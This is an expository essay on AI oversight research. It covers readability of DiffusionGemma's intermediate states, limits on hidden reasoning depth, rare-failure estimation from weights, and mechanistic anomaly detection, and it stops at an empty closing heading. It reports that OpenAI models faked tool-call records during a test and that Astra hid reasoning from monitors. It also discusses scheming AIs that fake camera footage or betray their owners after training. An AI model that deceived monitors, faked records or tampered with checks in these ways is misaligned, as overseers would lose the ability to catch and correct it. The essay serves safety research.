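Text diffusion models show how much depends on which states count as readable. Such a model starts with a block of random tokens, called a canvas, and repeatedly revises the whole block. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) studies DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model that Google built from a version of its Gemma 4 model. Between revisions, DiffusionGemma passes on the canvas tokens and a vector for each position, and nobody can read the vectors directly.

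Engels and colleagues calculated an upper bound of 608,016 steps, assuming the model makes up to 48 revisions and people can't read the vectors passed between them. That is 28.6 times the 21,235 they found for the comparable Gemma 4 model. If people can read what passes between revisions, the bound falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times the Gemma 4 figure. The model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, so the larger bound would often be about a third as high.

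The researchers then tested whether the vectors carried anything beyond readable tokens. Each vector is a blend of likely tokens at that position, weighted by the probabilities the model assigns them. They altered the blends so that only the eight most likely tokens kept their separate weights, or only those with a probability of at least 0.03. Either way, the model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. Most tokens above the probability threshold matched or resembled words at or near the same position in the finished text. Many of the top eight were harder to interpret, perhaps because the ranking of the other seven is almost arbitrary when one token has nearly all the probability.

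This is good evidence that the present model makes little use of unreadable information between revisions. A model with the same design could still learn to use more of it, and Engels and colleagues warn that heavy training for correct answers might make the vectors more opaque. They also distinguish reading a model's intermediate states from understanding how it got from one to the next. If a canvas changes from "The answer is 8" to "The answer is 7", a person can read both versions without learning what caused the change.

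### Deciding what is readable

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose two tests for whether a node is readable, and admit that neither provides a clean definition. In one, people try to answer questions about the computation by looking at the node. For example, researchers might add a hint to some prompts and see whether a classifier can tell from the written reasoning which prompts contained it. In a harder version, a model has to hide something from a monitor while solving problems that it cannot solve without written reasoning. Models have struggled to do so, which suggests that their text contains the reasoning that matters. But people who can answer these questions from a node might not be able to answer others. Researchers also need to know the right answers independently, which is easy for a hint they added but much harder for the model's internal reasoning steps.

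Another test is to look at what training rewarded. A model that learned to predict human writing should use words roughly as people do, because that makes its predictions accurate. Later training for correct answers weakens this argument because it rewards text that is useful to the model, whether or not people can follow it. Researchers can check for this by replacing the model's reasoning with a paraphrase. If the model then does worse, it may have been relying on something in the wording that people don't see, although unfamiliar phrasing can also cause mistakes. Someone must also judge whether the paraphrase keeps the original meaning.

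Sheffield and colleagues turn the idea about training into a stricter rule. They count a set of nodes as readable, or "natural-language-rooted", if three conditions hold:

- Training first taught the network to imitate material that people can understand at those nodes, such as text, code or images.
- The nodes output only tokens that got their meaning from that training, apart from a few markers to which people have assigned a meaning.
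- Nobody has redesigned the network, or trained it directly, to treat the tokens as a different kind of data.

The result also requires that training not adjust the tokens as if they were continuous numbers passing through the network. Normal later training, including reinforcement learning for correct answers, does not affect the result. Engineers can therefore apply the rule before they train a model, when it is still easy to choose another design.

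The drawback is that the rule's classifications can differ from what people can actually read. A chain of thought that training has turned into gibberish still counts as readable. Blends of several tokens count as opaque, though Brown-Cohen and colleagues would accept them. DiffusionGemma also counts as opaque, despite the experiments on its vectors. Sheffield and colleagues think that methods for interpreting such states are unlikely to replace written reasoning and will probably become less effective as models grow. Engels and colleagues have better evidence about this model, but a company choosing a design for its next model could not yet run their experiments on that model.

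The rule depends on what the network learned from and how engineers trained it afterwards, not on what any token now means to the network. Most of the judgement about meaning is therefore about the training data, where it is easier to make because people wrote most of the text and can read it. But the rule also allows training text from other models whose outputs count as natural-language-rooted. A series of models could each learn from the one before and drift away from ordinary language, and the last would still pass. Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge that some of this material may be hard to understand.

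The condition about "a different kind of data" is harder to apply without interpretation. Suppose engineers train one network to describe its activations in English and another to rebuild the activations from the description. The description might read like ordinary prose but encode thousands of numbers. Sheffield and colleagues exclude this case because the training directly rewards accurate reconstruction, so they don't have to decode the text. They still have to judge that the tokens now stand for activations rather than their ordinary meanings.

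Sheffield and colleagues consider a rule that doesn't depend on meaning and accepts any point where the network passes on only a few bits at a time. Engineers could check that without reading anything. But because the rule would measure only how much information the network passes on at once, it would also accept a model that reasons in invented tokens with no human meaning.

### What a low bound leaves open

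In early September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, used a looped transformer, which runs text through the same block of layers several times before producing a token. Looping multiplies the depth of the repeated part by the number of loops. Sheffield and colleagues cite a reply on X from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the depth of the computation graph for the company's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes the post at length. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future…*, confirms that Pachocki was responding to The Information's report and adds that he promised more details of the architecture later.

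The quoted statement does not define depth or give a figure for GPT-4. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies with secret designs report depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, calculated under the same rules, but GPT-4's design is not public. They think OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been as deep as GPT-4 or shallower, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of the paper, also pointed out that OpenAI might have set the number of loops low and be able to increase it easily.

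A low bound limits hidden reasoning but does not make the visible reasoning honest or complete. An earlier OpenAI study found that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought, even when researchers told them they were being monitored. But OpenAI's safety overview for Astra reports that the model controls its chain of thought better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the company's system card describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models. Gizmodo quotes the card's finding that, in one evaluation, simply telling Astra about a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately.

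It is unclear how much of this decline comes from greater depth. Pachocki said that monitoring was becoming harder for reasons that did not depend on changes in architecture. Sheffield and colleagues call the cause unclear but think the public evidence is consistent with depth being a significant part of it. Raschka notes that reusing layers doesn't by itself suppress written reasoning, though a model that does more work in each pass may need to write less. If Pachocki is right about both the depth and the cause, Astra's text became less informative even though its opaque depth stayed fairly low.

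Some harmful actions also need little hidden reasoning. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face during a test, and some of them faked records of their tool calls. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* argues that a model could devise a trick like faking records with less unseen reasoning than a full escape plan would take, then use the trick to do more reasoning unmonitored. Investigators learned much of what had happened by reading the models' chains of thought, according to Peter Wildeford, a policy researcher whom Kahn interviewed. They could do so because the models had written enough of it down, but a limit on depth doesn't require models to do that.

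## Estimating rare failures from the weights

A reflex that turns a camera to the wall needs neither search nor a long chain of hidden reasoning. The vault's owners could cover such reflexes, and every other cause of failure, with a claim about outputs. Write M for the network, D for a distribution of inputs, and C for a function that gives 1 if an output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. For x drawn from D, the claim is

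Pr[C(M(x)) = 1] ≤ ε.

This formula does not include any state inside the network. The evidence would still concern the network's mechanism, because the owners would estimate the probability by analysing the weights instead of watching the network behave.

The usual method is to run the network on random inputs and count the failures. As with the search detector, the rarer the failure, the more failure-free readings the owners need. If a network reads its sensors once a second, they would need about three years of readings without a failure to rule out a rate above one failure a year. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that if the probability of failure is far below 1/n, n samples almost always contain no failures, so the result cannot distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰. The difference matters because an input that is rare in D can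 become common when conditions change or when a thief looks for it.

Sampling is even less informative about a network that behaves well whenever it might be under test. *Low probability estimation*, a summary of a talk by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. The center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* adds that a highly intelligent system may not fall for situations staged to tempt it. Whatever would produce the later behaviour is already in the weights, so analysing them might reveal it. But the estimate would still cover only the input distribution D, so it would miss the failure if D gave no probability to inputs from 2032.

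### Presuming independence

Suppose a thief can empty the vault only if the network unlocks the door, silences the alarm and freezes the footage in response to the same reading. Each response occurs on one reading in a million. If the three are independent, the probability of all three together is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* uses the same numbers to show that estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million samples, while observing all three together would take about 10¹⁸.

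The presumption of independence treats quantities as unrelated until somebody finds a connection between them. The resulting estimates can be badly wrong. If a single pattern of light triggers all three responses, the probability of a robbery is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher than independence implies. An estimator that starts from independence therefore needs a way to account for connections once somebody finds them.

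### Earlier routes

Wu and Hilton applied the presumption to small language models with one, two or four layers. They defined eight distributions of random text and estimated how often a model would rank a given token as the most likely next one. They chose tokens with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, measured with 4.3 billion samples, and allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model.

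One of their approaches, importance sampling, draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the token more likely, then corrects for the change. If one in 100 of the sampled inputs produces the token, and the inputs that do are 10,000 times rarer under D, the estimate is 10⁻⁶. Their main alternative splits each of the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts and treats the parts as independent. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

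Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling tended to be the better of the two. Wu and Hilton remained interested in the other approach because importance sampling has to find an input that produces the failure, which may be hopeless if the trigger is something like a password.

However, uncorrelated parts may still be dependent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that assuming independence mainly causes overestimates for rare events. The paper's own method works towards the event in stages, estimating the chance of reaching each threshold given that the previous one was reached. Nine stages, each with a one in ten chance, would give 10⁻⁹. When overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, this method was more accurate than the older one in two of the three models and nearly tied with it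 in the third. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate. Overestimating is the preferable error when claiming that a probability is below some value.

An estimate can still be too low, and a proof would rule that out. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) proves lower bounds on the accuracy of a one-layer transformer that picks the largest of several numbers. Researchers turn their explanation of the network into a program that computes a worst-case bound, and a better explanation gives a tighter bound with less computation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the method as a way to judge how accurate and simple an explanation is, and cites follow-up papers from 2024 and 2025.

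The main obstacle to compact proofs is small errors that follow no pattern. A hundred errors of 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof has to allow for all of them having the same sign, which gives 1. The 2024 paper suggests that researchers might replace worst-case guarantees with heuristic ones about the typical case. That means giving up certainty and assuming that the errors are independent.

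### Carrying a distribution through the layers

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a heuristic method for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are networks of fully connected layers like SmartCredit. The method estimates a network's average output without running any inputs through it. If the last step outputs 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the average output is the probability of failure.

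In a simple example, a network has one input, x, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The first of its two hidden neurons outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and the second outputs −x when x is negative and 0 otherwise. The output neuron subtracts the second neuron's output from the first's and replaces a negative result with 0.

The two hidden neurons each have a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34. Their covariance is −0.16, because one always outputs 0 when the other is active. Ignoring the covariance gives their difference a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.34 + 0.34 = 0.68. Treating the difference as a bell curve and replacing its negative values with 0 then gives an average output of 0.33, while the true average is 0.40. Including the covariance raises the variance of the difference to 0.68 + 2 × 0.16 = 1.00 and the estimate to 0.40.

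Means and covariances are not always enough. A bell curve with the same mean and variance as one of these hidden neurons would put about a quarter of its values below 0, although the neuron never outputs a negative number. Statistics called higher-order cumulants can correct for this. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. The higher-order ones are all 0 for a bell curve, so they measure how a distribution departs from one.

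Cumulant propagation starts with the cumulants of the input and updates them in two steps per layer:

- When the layer takes weighted sums, means μ become Wμ and covariances Σ become WΣWᵀ, where W is the matrix of weights. Higher cumulants follow a similar rule, and this step adds no error of its own.
- When each neuron applies its function, the algorithm approximates that function by a short series of polynomials, fitted to a bell curve with the neuron's own mean and variance. It uses the series to estimate the new cumulants.

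The second step drops many small terms. In a wide random network, the covariances between different neurons are small, so the dropped terms shrink quickly as the network gets wider. A neuron's variance does not shrink like this, so the algorithm has to handle it separately. Without this correction and one other, making the network wider no longer reduced the error.

### Accuracy and cost against sampling

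For networks of fixed depth and width n, estimating the average from N samples takes about N × n² operations and gives a squared error proportional to 1/N. Wu and colleagues prove that, up to constant factors, the best version of their method achieves the same error with N × n operations when N is at least about n². The proof covers networks with polynomial activation functions, and it bounds the error averaged over networks with random weights, not the error for any particular network.

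The tests used random networks of width 256 with the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with 0. For the same number of arithmetic operations, the method's squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's with two hidden layers, and about 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight hidden layers, the method did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons don't measure running time, and the current implementation spends most of its time on operations that add little to the count.

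To test rare events, the researchers made the final neurons output 1 above a threshold and 0 below it. Their method, cumulant propagation, used about as many operations as taking 5,695 samples. Sampling that many times gives a worse estimate than guessing zero when the probability is below 1 in 5,695. Cumulant propagation had a relative error of under 30 percent at probabilities 100 times lower than that, around two in a million, and it beat all the alternatives until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower. This result is the most relevant to safety, but it was obtained on untrained networks.

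Depth is the method's main weakness even for random networks. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows in proportion to (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers and K is the highest order of cumulant tracked. In 2026 the Alignment Research Center and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a contest to find better methods. The first phase used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and the best entries tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey written with help from a language model, reports that the gain from third-order cumulants fell from a factor of 46 at 4 layers to 1.3 at 32. For the second phase, which runs until 17 October 2026, the organisers chose networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep to make cumulant methods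 more competitive.

### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center believes that something like this is possible for every network. Its matching sampling principle concerns a network with weights θ whose input has two parts, a context c and a remainder x. For every network design there is an estimator G, and for every θ there is an explanation π of roughly the same length as the weights or shorter. For every error tolerance ε, three conditions then hold:

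- G takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network on 1/ε² samples.
- Averaged over random contexts, G is at least as accurate as those samples would be:

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].

- G is "mechanistic".

The context prevents a trick. Without it, the explanation could simply state the answer.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the principle is not yet a precise conjecture. Roughly, the estimator must never rely on the assumption that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the programme, illustrates this with the task of estimating an average over all whole numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion), where each number counts as +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number.

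Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds 520 with an even count (+1) and 480 with an odd count (−1), so the values add up to 40. A sampler divides by 1,000 and estimates an average of 0.04. A mechanistic estimator presumes that the values are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1. Under that presumption, the unchecked numbers have an expected sum of zero whatever the 1,000 results were, so it divides 40 by all 2³⁰ numbers and estimates about 0.00000004. Mathematicians have proved that the two values are about equally common, so the sampler's 0.04 is mostly due to chance.

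The mechanistic estimator does much worse than sampling when a function has a pattern that the estimator has not been given. Suppose a function always outputs 1. Sampling 100 inputs gives the correct estimate of 1. Without an explanation of why the output is always 1, the mechanistic estimator counts only the 100 inputs it has checked and estimates almost 0.

The estimator does not generalise from good behaviour, which is an advantage when a network may be behaving well only because it is being tested. But its estimate then depends on how complete the explanation is. If the explanation leaves out the pattern of light that triggers all three responses in the vault, the estimator could give 10⁻¹⁸ when the true probability is 10⁻⁶.

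### From random weights to a deployed network

The vault's network is trained, and training creates connections that a random network would be very unlikely to have. If the low-order cumulants are then no longer the largest, dropping the rest no longer gives a good approximation. By the end of 2025, the Alignment Research Center had made what it called substantial progress on networks with two layers of weights, only the second of them trained, but had not solved the problem. Its researchers expect every surprising regularity in a network to have a structural explanation, perhaps one too complex for people to understand. *A Mike's-Eye View* admits that the researchers don't fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into advice for an estimator, and says that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

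Even a complete theory of structure might not help someone who has only the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, which the same account describes as a way of rewriting a program so that no efficient observer can learn more from the code than its inputs and outputs reveal. If someone could hide a mechanism in a network's weights this way, analysing the weights would be hopeless in the worst case. The Alignment Research Center therefore plans to watch training and record each structure as it forms. In this version of the principle, an explaining algorithm would run alongside training and roughly double the total computation. Anyone who bought a finished network would also need its training record.

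Another difficulty is that the vault's owners know their real sensor readings only from examples, whereas Wu and colleagues used inputs with an exact mathematical description. The Alignment Research Center proposes learning about the inputs from samples while still analysing the network mechanistically. If the readings follow a bell curve with an unknown mean, for example, the owners can estimate the mean from data and calculate the network's average output from the fitted curve. The Center justifies treating the inputs and the network differently because training may have shaped the network to fool people, whereas natural processes have not shaped the data to do so. This assumption about the data is reasonable for weather and traffic, but not for sensor readings that a thief arranges.

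If these problems were solved, engineers could use the estimates to reduce a risk as well as measure it. The estimates change smoothly with the weights, so training could lower the estimated probability of a failure that had never appeared in a sample. Wu and colleagues tested this kind of training on a harmless task, using estimates instead of samples to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. It worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates are reliable only for random weights. In a safety application, training might also find weights that lower the estimate without lowering the risk, so the estimator would have to stay accurate during such training.

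### Deciding which outputs are catastrophic

The claim also needs the function C. For the vault, C could return 1 whenever the network simultaneously sends the signals to unlock the door, silence the alarm and freeze the footage. Engineers know which wires carry those signals, so C relies on an input-output label. A claim that the network never compares predicted footage needs an internal label or a substitute for one.

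Two researchers who disagree about whether some state inside the network represents the footage can still agree on C and calculate the same probability. They can test C on examples before using it, and rewrite it if a borderline output shows that it is vague. Choosing a definition would not settle their disagreement about what the internal state represents.

C is much harder to write for a language model, where the catastrophe might be "undermines human control". The Alignment Research Center suggests that a group of language models could investigate and classify each output. C would then contain neural networks, which the estimator would have to analyse together with M. Calculating the probability would not require anyone to interpret these networks' internal states, but someone would still have to judge whether their classifications were correct. If M were more capable than C, it might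 also produce catastrophic outputs that C classified as safe. A very low estimate would then be accurate about how often C flags an output, but would not be useful evidence that M is safe.

The diamond report's problem also arises here, because a convincing fake would pass if C were computed from the vault's footage. *A Mike's-Eye View* describes the difference between making the world good and making the user think it is good as a real technical problem, and the choice of what to align a system to as the most neglected part of the programme. Neyman (2023), in *Heuristic Arguments*, describes the hope of using the same kind of explanation to flag outputs that look good for unusual reasons.

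## No mechanism that was absent in training

The vault's owners might catch even a convincing fake diamond by examining how their network computed its prediction of the camera footage. The network could predict the same image on an ordinary night and on the night of a theft, but through different computations. The owners would like to claim that the network never predicts a safe-looking vault through a mechanism that was absent on the trusted set. Mechanistic anomaly detection is a proposed way to check this claim, one input at a time.

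### Explaining the trusted cases

Paul Christiano described the method in 2022, in the Alignment Research Center's follow-up to the diamond report. It has four parts:

- A function f combines the network with a property of its output. Here the network takes in a situation and a plan and predicts the next hour of footage, and f is 1 if that footage shows the diamond and 0 if it doesn't.
- The trusted set D contains cases in which the diamond was really there whenever it appeared on camera.
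- An explanation π accounts for f's behaviour on D in terms of the network's weights and the inputs.
- The test takes a new input x* and measures how much of the difference between f(x*) and the average of f on D is due to the mechanisms in π.

If π accounts for little of the difference, the detector flags the input as an anomaly.

Suppose the network works like a simulation of physics. The image might then stay the same from one frame to the next because the diamond's atoms stay in place and keep reflecting light in the same way. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the image still doesn't change, but only because the thief studied the diamond and built something that reflects light in the same way. The original explanation doesn't hold for this input, because it relied on the atoms staying in place.

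The explanation also fails if the thief feeds a recording to the cameras, because the cameras no longer receive light from the diamond. Christiano thinks it would fail even if the thief replaced the diamond with an atom-for-atom copy. Atoms normally stay put because they resist small disturbances, whereas here a huge disturbance happened to end in the same arrangement. He suggests that if a thief's actions left the diamond on camera for the normal reason, we could reasonably say the thief had not stolen it.

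### Unusual inputs and unusual processing

Ordinary anomaly detection flags unusual measurements. Mark Xu, who worked on mechanistic anomaly detection with Christiano, gave the example of a factory that rejects widgets far from the average in a 2023 discussion with the podcast host Daniel Filan. Mechanistic anomaly detection flags unusual processing instead. If a network has learned to add and then receives larger numbers than any in its training data, the input is unusual, but there is no anomaly as long as the network uses the same algorithm.

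An ordinary input can also trigger unusual processing. Filan raised the case of an AI that plans to behave well until day 50 and then take over. Suppose its training ended on day 40. Xu replied that any explanation of its good behaviour would have to include the fact that the check "is it before day 50?" always gave the same answer. On day 50 the answer changes, so the explanation no longer applies, even if the rest of that day's input is familiar. The detector could flag the change without anyone knowing what the AI was about to do.

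The method may therefore work without anyone knowing what the network's internal connections represent. An explanation could list connections and their effects when the network runs on trusted inputs, and a computer could check whether those connections account for a new output. The owners would have to know that the diamond was there in the trusted cases, but they could confirm this by opening the vault.

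### Telling two mechanisms apart

Even if theft and safekeeping always involve different mechanisms, there may be no practical way to tell which one produced a given output. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with the Fermat test for prime numbers. The test takes a number n, raises some smaller number a to the power n, and divides the result by n. If the remainder is a, n passes.

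The number 563 passes the test because it is prime, and every prime passes. But 561 also passes for every choice of a, although it equals 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting 1 from each of its factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560. Numbers like 561 are called Carmichael numbers. The test gives the same output for two different reasons, and its calculation doesn't show which one applies.

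Suppose someone knew only this test and used it to search for a large prime with some rare property. If the property was much more common among Carmichael numbers than among primes, the search would probably return a Carmichael number. Similarly, an AI that searched for plans with good predicted footage could select one that involved tampering, even though nothing in its predictor distinguished tampering from safety.

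Mathematicians have since found better tests that separate primes from Carmichael numbers. Christiano knew of no function with two clearly distinct mechanisms that nobody could efficiently tell apart. He considered this weak evidence that distinct mechanisms can always be distinguished, partly because "distinct mechanisms" was too vague for people to search for counterexamples. People used the Fermat test for many years before they had a reliable one, so training might also find a predictor without finding any way to separate its mechanisms. He gave about a 20 percent chance that some precise version of "distinct mechanisms can always be distinguished" is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering.

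If no such version is true, other methods could fail too. Interpretability research would not help the owners if no efficient procedure could separate the two cases. Training a network to answer questions honestly would not help either, because the network could not learn to report a difference it could not compute. ARC suggests some alternatives, such as making the sensors so hard to fool that guarding the diamond is easier than faking the footage.

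### Novel defences and habitual betrayal

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, an essay by David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, argues that the method could flag good behaviour and miss bad behaviour.

Suppose nobody used nanobots in any trusted case. A robber now sends a swarm of them to take the diamond, and the AI builds its own swarm and shoots them down, so the diamond drops back into place before it leaves the vault. The diamond is safe, but it was protected by a mechanism that appeared in no trusted case. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any method would classify this defence as normal and camera tampering as anomalous. He expects false alarms to be common, perhaps whenever a robber brings a slightly different drill. His former colleagues expected them only in stranger cases, but he points out that nobody can settle the disagreement without a working algorithm.

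Christiano had already raised a version of this problem. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted cases, a clever defence would be as new as tampering, and the detector might flag it as readily. He thought this might be acceptable when the aim is to catch an AI that turns on its overseers, because people could examine each flagged case. But people may not have time to examine a defence against nanobots before the robber gets away.

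Matolcsi's other objection concerns an AI that has always acted to gain power in the long run. It behaved well during training because that served its aim, and it betrays its owners once betrayal serves that aim better. If we describe its reasons broadly enough, the AI is doing what it has always done, for the same reason. Matolcsi adds that such an AI might also have made small, unnoticed moves against its owners during training, so the betrayal would not be entirely new.

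Xu's answer to the day-50 example works against some AIs like this, because the owners can insist on a detailed explanation. "The AI pursues its own advantage" explains its good behaviour only if they add that behaving well was always the best way to gain an advantage, which is no longer true on the day of the betrayal. But a rule that flags every change in something that was constant during training would also flag the first input from a new year. As Filan pointed out, dates can affect much of what a system does.

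### How finely to divide reasons

Matolcsi's two objections apply to opposite ways of dividing reasons. If the owners divide them finely, almost every event has a new reason, but if they divide them coarsely, even betrayal has a reason that was present in training.

| What happens | Reason: the exact steps that led to the footage | Reason: the diamond is there and the cameras record it | Reason: the network does whatever serves its long-run advantage |
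|---|---|---|---|
| A robber brings a new drill and the door holds | Anomaly | Normal | Normal |
| The AI shoots down a swarm of nanobots | Anomaly | Normal | Normal |
| A scheming AI takes the diamond and fakes the footage | Anomaly | Anomaly | Normal |

An algorithm that Christiano sketched for a simple case shows the effect in numbers. Suppose there are several separate reasons why the diamond can appear on camera, and reason k accounts for a share pₖ of its appearances in the trusted set. The owners don't know which reasons are bad, but they believe that the bad ones together account for at most a share ε. A set S of reasons is then "plausibly good" if

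Σ pₖ over S ≥ 1 − ε.

For a new input, the algorithm finds the plausibly good set that explains the least of the output. If that set leaves most of the output unexplained, the algorithm flags the input.

Suppose an undisturbed diamond accounts for 90 percent of appearances, a robber whom the AI stopped accounts for 9.99 percent, and a faulty camera accounts for 0.01 percent. The owners set ε at 0.1 percent. The first two reasons together cover 99.99 percent, so they form a plausibly good set. This set doesn't explain an image from a faulty camera, so the algorithm flags it. The algorithm doesn't flag an image of a diamond that the AI saved from a robber, because any set without that reason covers at most 90.01 percent, which is too little to be plausibly good.

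Now suppose the owners divide "a robber whom the AI stopped" into 1,000 equally common kinds, one for each combination of tool and defence. Each kind accounts for about 0.01 percent of appearances. A set that leaves out any one kind is still plausibly good, so the algorithm flags every successful defence as if it were a faulty camera, even though the network and the vault have not changed.

Christiano calls errors like this mild and manageable, because the owners can choose a smaller ε if they prepare the trusted set carefully enough. A smaller ε would help with kinds of defence that appear in the trusted set, but not with the nanobots, which account for no appearances there, and a robber can always bring something new.

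The middle column of the table gives the verdicts the owners want, and Xu described a similar aim. The diamond should appear on camera for the normal reason, but it can be in the vault for any reason, even that the AI won it by beating the devil at chess. The owners should therefore test only the last part of the causal chain, from the diamond to the image. To do that, they have to find where this part begins in the network's computation. They could look for a state that represents the diamond, but that would require an internal label.

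### Finding the diamond with two sensors

ARC proposes avoiding the label by using more than one sensor. Suppose the vault has a camera and a scale, and the diamond is present in half the trusted cases. Each sensor then reports a diamond about half the time. Both report a diamond together in about half the cases, because the same diamond sets off both. If the sensors were independent, this would happen in only about a quarter of cases. The owners can identify "the diamond is there" as whatever produces this agreement, without deciding what any state means.

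For a new input, the algorithm looks for a set of mechanisms that meets three conditions:

- It explains nearly all of the agreement between the sensors in the trusted cases, say 99.9 percent.
- It explains why the camera reports a diamond now, and why the scale does.
- It does not explain why both report one together.

The algorithm flags the input if such a set exists. One does exist when somebody has interfered with each sensor separately, because the two sensors almost never went wrong together in the trusted cases, and an explanation loses almost nothing by leaving out joint errors. No such set exists when the AI has shot down the nanobots. Any explanation of the two readings then has to include the rescued diamond, and the trusted cases already require a link from a diamond to both sensors at once.

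Xu illustrated the aim with five levers that cost a dollar each to pull. The first three together build a wall that stops the robber, the fourth switches on one sensor, and the fifth switches on the other. A planner that only has to turn both sensors on will pull the last two, because that costs two dollars and the wall costs three. If it also has to pass the test, it should build the wall instead.

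Filan asked about an AI that is simply good at getting what it wants. "The AI wanted both sensors to report a diamond" would then explain both readings. Xu answered that the explanation has to describe how the plan worked, and that the plan still had to deal with each sensor separately. This answer depends on how much detail an explanation must include, which again raises the question of how finely to divide reasons.

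### Removing part of a plan

Matolcsi describes a related proposal, which relies on the fact that incomplete tampering tends to produce inconsistent footage. Suppose an honest plan for guarding the vault has ten steps. If someone leaves out the step that locks the door, a robber may take the diamond, but the footage will be consistent because every camera will show an empty vault. If the plan is to fake the footage and someone leaves out the step that deals with the second camera, one camera will show a diamond and the other won't. The owners could therefore delete parts of a plan, have the predictor forecast the footage each time, and reject the plan if any forecast is inconsistent across cameras.

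Matolcsi considers this a clever idea that might be useful in some cases, but he has four doubts about it.

The first is that nobody knows a principled way to do it. He thinks experiments that delete random parts of an input, or add noise to a network's activations, are promising. But he doesn't see why these experiments would need ARC's kind of explanation, and suspects that ARC added the idea once it realised that the original proposal failed on novel events.

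He is less worried about the number of possible deletions. A plan with 50 steps has about 10¹⁵ subsets, but an efficient search could probably find the revealing ones.

Delegation is harder to deal with. An AI could hire people to tamper with the cameras, or build another AI to do it. If half of the first AI's own actions were then left out, the tampering would probably either not happen or succeed completely, and the footage would be consistent either way. As Matolcsi understands it, ARC's answer is to delete parts of the explanation, such as "the hired people will tamper with the second camera", instead of parts of the plan. He doesn't understand how this would work. An honest defence succeeds partly because gravity is constant, and he has no idea whether the predicted footage would stay consistent without that fact in the explanation.

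Finally, the robber, rather than the AI, may tamper with the cameras. Suppose a robber attacks every camera and an honest AI defends them all. With half the AI's actions removed, half the cameras show the robber's false footage and the rest show the truth, so the test rejects the honest plan. ARC acknowledges this weakness and has no solution to it. Matolcsi finds the other problems more worrying, but this one seems the most damaging for a vault, because a robber has an obvious reason to tamper with the cameras.

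The test also fails against an AI that doesn't fake anything. If losing the diamond is catastrophic and nobody could stop the theft in time, the AI can let the cameras show an empty vault.

### Comparing with a slow model that people trust

Another reply avoids the problem of dividing reasons by defining an anomaly in terms of the model's answers. In safe distillation, the owners have a trusted model T that gives good answers but is slow, perhaps because it writes out long chains of thought, so they train a faster model U to give the same answers. They worry that U may match T only until it detects that training is over. An anomaly is any input on which U's answer differs from T's. The detector has to find such inputs in about the time U takes to run, since otherwise the owners might as well use T.

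This definition is precise. A defence against nanobots is not an anomaly if T would choose the same one, so nobody has to decide whether it has the usual reason. Matolcsi agrees that this problem is strictly easier than the general one, and says ARC expects to have to solve it on the way to solving the general one. It could be solvable in principle, because U learned to predict T's answers and may still contain the information needed to predict them.

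But the detector also has to find that information, and Matolcsi is very pessimistic about this. As he understood the plan, researchers would look for parts of U that play the same role as parts of T. In his example, U is a strong chess network and T is an exhaustive search through every possible continuation, which takes exponential time. The two often choose the same move, but he can't imagine matching the network's activations to parts of the search. He thinks the prospects are no better when U answers in a single forward pass and T reasons in writing. If the models can also search the web or consult people, any explanation of why they agree has to include facts about what the web contains and what people say.

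Safe distillation also requires a model T that the owners trust completely and that can do everything they want from U, only more slowly. If U is useful because it can solve problems that no trusted model can solve at any speed, the owners have nothing to compare it with.

### The state of the theory in 2026

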